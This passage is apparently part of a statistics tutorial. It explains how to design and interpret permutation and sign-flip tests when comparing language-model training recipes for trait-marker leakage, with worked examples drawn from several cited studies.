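The 70 assignments are equally likely under the null hypothesis only if the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint probability distribution unchanged. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, state this condition for a model's answers. For the counts $z_1,\dots,z_8$ from eight runs, it is

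$$(z_1,\dots,z_8)\overset{d}{=}(z_{\pi(1)},\dots,z_{\pi(8)})$$

for every reordering $\pi$, where $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". Independent runs that differ only in their recipe and random seed meet this condition when the recipe has no effect. But if the team trained every recipe A run before a software update and every recipe B run after it, the two groups could differ even with identical recipes. Discarding failed runs of only one recipe would cause the same problem. The team can't detect either fault from the eight counts, so it has to know how the runs were made.

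If some runs are related, the team can use only the rearrangements that preserve the relationship. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) explains this for paired and repeated measurements. If each recipe B run had used the same seed as the recipe A run with the same number, the team could swap labels only within each pair. Each swap reverses the sign of that pair's difference, so this is called a *sign-flip test*.

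The four differences, 28, −8, 51 and 3, total 74. Of the 16 possible sign patterns, three give a total of at least 74, so the p-value is 3/16 (0.19) one-sided and 6/16 (0.38) two-sided. According to *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, shuffling requires exchangeable errors, while sign-flipping requires errors that are independent and symmetric.

### The smallest attainable p-value

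With few runs, even the clearest possible result has a fairly large p-value. The table gives the smallest p-value possible for each design. The unpaired design reaches it when every recipe A run leaks more than every recipe B run, and the paired design reaches it when recipe A leaks more in every pair.

| Runs per recipe | Unpaired, one-sided | Unpaired, two-sided | Paired, one-sided | Paired, two-sided |
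|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/20 (0.050) | 2/20 (0.100) | 1/8 (0.125) | 2/8 (0.250) |
| 4 | 1/70 (0.014) | 2/70 (0.029) | 1/16 (0.063) | 2/16 (0.125) |
| 5 | 1/252 (0.004) | 2/252 (0.008) | 1/32 (0.031) | 2/32 (0.063) |
| 6 | 1/924 (0.001) | 2/924 (0.002) | 1/64 (0.016) | 2/64 (0.031) |

For $k$ pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is $1/2^k$. Pairing can remove a lot of noise if a seed affects both recipes in the same way, but a team with only four or five pairs can't get a two-sided p-value below 0.05, however large the difference between recipes. Generating more answers doesn't lower any of these minimums.

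#### Drawing assignments at random

With 15 runs of each recipe there are about 155 million assignments, so software usually draws a random sample of them. If $b$ of $m$ random assignments are at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the simpler fraction $b/m$ is wrong. Under the null hypothesis, the real assignment is one of the equally likely assignments, and it is always at least as extreme as itself. Checking every assignment therefore can never give a p-value of zero, so checking only some of them can't justify one.

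The size of the error depends on how many assignments the software draws. A team that uses $b/m$ with 20 random draws and rejects the null hypothesis at 0.05 will reject it in 2/21, or 9.5%, of experiments with no real difference. With 1,000 draws the figure is 5.1%, and the excess hardly matters unless a study runs many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. About 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if none has a real effect, and no correction for multiple testing will remove them.

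*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula is exact if every draw is different and none repeats the real assignment. Most software allows repeats, which makes the formula slightly conservative. For five runs against five, with 100 draws and none as extreme as the real assignment, the formula gives 0.0099, compared with an exact value of 0.0080. The invented team has only 70 assignments, so it should list them all.

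Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) describes an objection by Pesarin and Salmaso to adding the real assignment to the shuffled ones. If the recipes differ, the observed statistic comes from a different distribution than the shuffled statistics, so it shouldn't be pooled with them. This is a reasonable objection when estimating a distribution, but a weak objection to the test, because a p-value is calculated on the assumption that the recipes don't differ.

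### What each kind of shuffle supports

Relabelling whole runs supports a claim about new runs, but only on the same 50 questions. To learn about new questions, the team can keep the eight models fixed and swap the recipe labels within each question.

Suppose recipe A produced 20, 16, 13, 10 and 7 markers on the five library questions, and recipe B produced 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2. On the other 45 questions, recipe A produced one more marker than recipe B on 30, one fewer on 8, and the same number on 7. The differences again add up to 74. If their signs are flipped at random, the probability of a total at least this far from zero is about 0.000015.

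The five library questions are closely related, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. If the team flips all five together as one block, the p-value rises to about 0.00024, which is still very small.

| What the team relabels | Two-sided p-value | What a small value would support |
|---|---|---|
| Whole runs | 0.26 | New runs would differ on these questions |
| Questions, with the library questions as a block | 0.00024 | These eight models would differ on new questions |
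| Single answers | About 4 in 10¹¹ | These eight models differ on these questions |

The first two p-values don't conflict, because they concern different claims.

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) shows how easily readers could confuse the two claims. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues added mistakes typical of English learners to test prompts and compared each clean prompt with its altered version in a paired randomisation test. On WinoBias, which measures gender stereotypes in how a model interprets pronouns, an error rate of 30% raised the bias score of all five models tested. The score rose from 29.2 to 34.4 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.7 to 12.2 for Qwen2.5-32B.

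Their test supports a claim about new prompts for the same models. For a claim about other models, the evidence is that all five models showed an increase, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/32, or 0.063. Even that overstates the evidence, because three of the five are Qwen models and probably have a lot in common.

#### Shuffling single answers

Shuffling single answers is the right method for some questions, such as whether a change in a prompt's wording affects one particular system's output. Rauba and colleagues test this by drawing one set of answers to a prompt and another to an altered version, then shuffling the answers between the two sets. They compare the sets by how similar pairs of answers are in meaning, but they shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores. The scores aren't exchangeable because each answer contributes to many of them.

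The invented team's answers have a similar problem. Even if the recipe has no effect, answers from a leaky run are more likely to contain the marker than answers from other runs. Single answers are therefore not exchangeable between runs, and shuffling them can't support a claim about new runs. It can't support a claim about new questions either, because answers to the same question also tend to agree.

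#### Claims about new runs and new prompts together

A claim about new runs on new questions needs evidence at both the run level and the prompt level. Even two small p-values can overstate that evidence, because each test leaves out the variation that the other covers. Suppose both tests give p = 0.04. If the two sources of error are independent, roughly normal and equally large, the combined standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times either one alone, and the p-value for the joint claim is about 0.15. A mixed-effects model with random effects for runs and prompts adds up these variances, but with four runs of each recipe it can't estimate the variance between runs very precisely.

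Another solution is to give each run its own random draw of 50 questions. The differences between runs then include the effect of the questions, so relabelling whole runs accounts for variation from both training seeds and questions. With the variance components assumed in the previous section, this would raise the standard deviation of a run's rate only from about 5.0 to 5.2 points. The team would need 400 questions for eight runs, but no extra training.

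### When 296 runs count as eight

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, treat training seeds as their units of analysis. They studied reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the answers that software rewards. Their software assigned rewards by coin toss, so the rewards contained no information about which answers were correct. They took copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training, trained them on arithmetic problems, and tested each result on 200 held-out problems.

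One copy started at 13.5% accuracy. Training it with eight different seeds gave accuracies of 2.5%, 5.0%, 16.0%, 17.5%, 59.0%, 67.5%, 77.0% and 77.5%. The mean gain is 26.8 points, but a sign-flip test on the eight gains gives a two-sided p-value of 26/256, or 0.10. The gain would be highly significant in a test that treated the 1,600 test answers as independent, but as Mao and colleagues point out, 200 evaluation questions don't provide 200 independent training seeds.

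Mao and colleagues also compared copies from the main stage of OLMo-2's original training with copies from a later stage that used more carefully chosen data. None of the 200 random-reward runs from the main stage reached a final accuracy of at least 50%, compared with 15 of the 96 runs from the later stage. Because all 296 runs reused the same eight seeds, they averaged the results for each seed within each stage and compared the eight pairs of averages. The smallest two-sided p-value this comparison can give is 2/256, or about 0.008. They limit their conclusion to the saved copies they tested.

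They also state that their sign-flip test assumes either that the two results in each pair are exchangeable or that the differences are independent and symmetric about zero. Equal means are not enough, because if training usually did slight harm and occasionally helped a great deal, the mean gain could be zero without the gains being symmetric. This matters for the eight gains above, since four are large and the other four are close to zero or negative.

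Mao and colleagues corrected for multiple testing, both within groups of related tests and across all 290. They acknowledge that they chose most of these analyses after seeing the results. The correction covers the listed tests but not the other analyses and training settings they could have chosen.

### When every persona reads the same paraphrases

Paired tests can also fail because all the units saw the same prompts. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, studied surveys in which a language model plays many shopper personas and says whether each would buy a product. Small changes in wording can affect the answers, so a careful surveyor presents several paraphrases of each message. The surveyor then calculates each persona's preference between two messages and applies a standard paired test to the personas.

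To measure how often this goes wrong, Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of a single message about buying sneakers into two halves and compared them as if they were different messages, so any significant difference was a false positive. With 50 personas, the *sign test*, which counts how many personas prefer each message, gave a false positive in 31% to 72% of trials instead of the intended 5%. These figures exclude one model that always answered yes. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also considers the size of each preference, failed too.

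Both tests treat the personas as independent, but every persona read the same paraphrases. If one half happened to contain more persuasive wording, most personas would prefer that half. Adding personas made the problem worse because it increased the apparent sample size without adding new wording.

Helm and Priebe's alternative averages the difference over personas for each paraphrase, then flips the signs of those averages. In the same trials with 50 personas, this gave false positives 2% to 8% of the time. A marker study would make the original mistake if it asked the same 50 questions in 15 bystander contexts and counted the contexts as 15 independent results.

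The false-positive trials are better evidence than the paper's theory. In Helm and Priebe's published statistical model, a paraphrase affects both messages equally, so its effect would cancel when the messages are equally persuasive, and the sign test would work. In the trials, the two halves contained different paraphrases, so their effects didn't cancel.

The proposed test also needs more paraphrases than the paper implies. With five, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, yet Helm and Priebe report results below 0.05 in up to 67% of trials comparing sneakers with boots. Their published procedure draws sign patterns at random and leaves out the +1, so some of these p-values probably fell below 0.05 by chance. They also claim that adding personas will eventually reveal any real difference, even with a single paraphrase. But flipping the sign of a single difference doesn't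 change its absolute value, so the two-sided p-value would always be 1.

Their advice to use more paraphrases is still sound. For a 14-billion-parameter Mistral model with 50 personas, the test detected the difference between sneakers and boots in 49% of trials when it used 5 paraphrases with 20 repeats each. With 20 paraphrases and 5 repeats each, which gives the same number of answers, it detected the difference in every trial. Part of this improvement comes from the lower minimum p-value, since 20 paraphrases allow more than a million sign patterns.

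### Many bystander contexts at once

If the team compares recipes A and B in 15 bystander contexts, one of them may show a large difference by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. The team needs at least six runs of each recipe to be able to get a p-value that low, because the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.014 with four runs of each and 0.0040 with five.

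The team can avoid this by testing the largest difference. For each of the 70 ways to label the runs, it calculates the difference between the recipes in all 15 contexts and records only the largest. It keeps each run's 15 rates together when it shuffles the labels, so the shuffled data preserve any tendency for a model that leaks in one context to leak in the others. The corrected p-value for a context is the share of the 70 recorded values that are at least as large as its observed difference. Suppose this gives the following results for three of the contexts.

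| Context | Recipe A minus recipe B | Labellings with a largest difference at least this big | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archivist | 9.0 points | 2 of 70 | 0.029 |
| Bookseller | 5.5 points | 8 of 70 | 0.11 |
| Chef | 3.7 points | 21 of 70 | 0.30 |

The smallest possible corrected p-value is still 1/70, however many contexts the team tests. With 15 contexts, a Bonferroni correction would raise that minimum to 0.21. Testing more contexts can still raise the corrected p-value for a given difference, because a difference that large is more likely to appear by chance in at least one context. This effect is small when the contexts behave alike, since the largest of 15 similar numbers is not much larger than any one of them.

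A context whose rates vary a lot between runs can dominate the list of largest differences and hide a smaller, more consistent effect in another context. Dividing each difference by its standard error before taking the largest reduces this problem. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state*, a study of brain activity, describes a test of this kind. For each shuffle, the test flips the sign of a participant's whole curve, calculates a t-statistic at every time lag and keeps the largest. Participants correspond to training runs, and time lags correspond to bystander contexts.

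If the team only wants to know whether recipe B leaks less overall, it can average the 15 rates for each run and do a single test. It should decide this in advance.

#### Grids of training and evaluation contexts

Suppose the team trains one model in each of 15 contexts and tests every model in all 15. It wants to know whether the marker leaks more between contexts that produce similar activity inside the model. In a grid with a row for each training context and a column for each evaluation context, 210 cells pair two different contexts. The rates in these cells aren't independent, because a training context that leaks widely raises all 14 rates in its row, and an evaluation context that tends to bring out the marker raises all 14 in its column.

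The rows and columns stand for the same contexts, so the team has to relabel them together. In this procedure, called a Mantel test, the team leaves the emission rates in place and shuffles the context names in the table of similarities. If "chef" and "pilot" change places, both their rows and their columns move. Fifteen contexts allow more than a trillion orderings, but four allow only 24, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.042. A small p-value supports a claim about other contexts of the same kind. It can't separate the effect of a training context from the effect of its seed, because the team trained only one model in each context.

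This shuffle can't test whether each model produces the marker most in its own training context, because it leaves every trained context on the diagonal. To test that, the team would shuffle which column counts as each model's own. The earlier subliminal-learning experiment had three traits and one student for each, so there are only six such arrangements and the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, although the published interval for the effect excluded zero.

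### Unequal variation between recipes

The null hypothesis in a permutation test is that the recipes produce the same distribution of rates, which is stricter than equal means. Recipes A and B probably also differ in spread, with standard deviations of 4.9 and 0.75 points, so a small p-value could partly reflect that difference.

Suppose recipe C leaks 1% in four runs out of five and 21% in the fifth, while recipe D leaks about 5% every time. Both leak 5% on average. If the team trains four models with each, there is a 41% chance ($0.8^4$) that all four recipe C models leak 1%. Every recipe C model would then leak less than every recipe D model, and the two-sided p-value would be 0.029. The team could correctly conclude that the recipes differ and that a typical recipe C run leaks less, but not that recipe C leaks less on average, because its sample would have missed the runs that leak 21%.

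A common remedy is to use the difference divided by its standard error as the statistic, as in Welch's test. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* also proposes a statistic designed for unequal variances. But when each recipe has the same number of runs, dividing by Welch's standard error doesn't change the order of the 70 assignments, so the p-value for recipes A and B would still be 0.26.

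This remedy helps more when the groups differ in size. Suppose the team has 5 runs of a recipe with a standard deviation of 5 points and 20 runs of another with a standard deviation of 1 point. The true standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, but shuffling the raw rates gives only about 1.2 because most of the data come from the less variable recipe, so false positives would be much too common. Training the same number of models with each recipe reduces this problem, but only more runs would reliably reveal a rare bad outcome like recipe C's.

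### When the difference is not significant

With four runs of each recipe, the test could easily miss a real difference of several points, so a p-value of 0.26 doesn't show that recipes A and B leak equally. Rauba and colleagues likewise say that a non-significant result from their own test means only that the test detected no change in meaning.

The team can calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the recipes by subtracting a possible difference from every recipe A rate and repeating the permutation test. The interval contains every difference that the test doesn't reject. With four runs of each recipe, the test rejects a difference at the 2/70 level only when the adjusted recipe A rates are all above or all below the recipe B rates. Recipe A's rates run from 0.8% to 11.6% and recipe B's from 0.6% to 2.4%, so the interval runs from 0.8 − 2.4 = −1.6 points to 11.6 − 0.6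 = 11.0 points, with a confidence level of 97%. This assumes that changing the recipe shifts every run's rate by the same amount, which seems doubtful here because the spreads differ so much.

To claim that leakage is absent or negligible, the team has to decide beforehand how much it would tolerate. Suppose it sets the limit at 2 points under the chef prompt. The no-marker rate is zero, so recipe B's leakage is its mean rate of 1.4%. From the variation between its four runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on that mean is

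$$1.4+2.35\times\frac{0.75}{\sqrt{4}}\approx 2.3\text{ points}$$

The factor 2.35 comes from the t-distribution for four runs. The upper limit is above the 2-point tolerance, so the team can't claim that recipe B meets it. Eight runs with the same mean and spread would give an upper limit of 1.9 points, and the team could then make the claim for these 50 questions. Raising the tolerance to 3 points after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of setting one.

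To claim that leakage is within the tolerance in all 15 contexts, the team has to show it in each one. A single failure defeats the claim, so the team doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, but it needs enough runs for all 15 upper limits to fall below the tolerance.

An occasional run may leak badly even when the mean is low, so the team may also want to limit the share of runs that do. Mao and colleagues calculate that if none of eight runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 36.9%, the upper end of a 95% interval. By the same calculation, if none of four recipe B runs leaks more than 5%, as many as 60% of future runs might still do so. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs leak that much, the team would have to train 59 models and find none that does.
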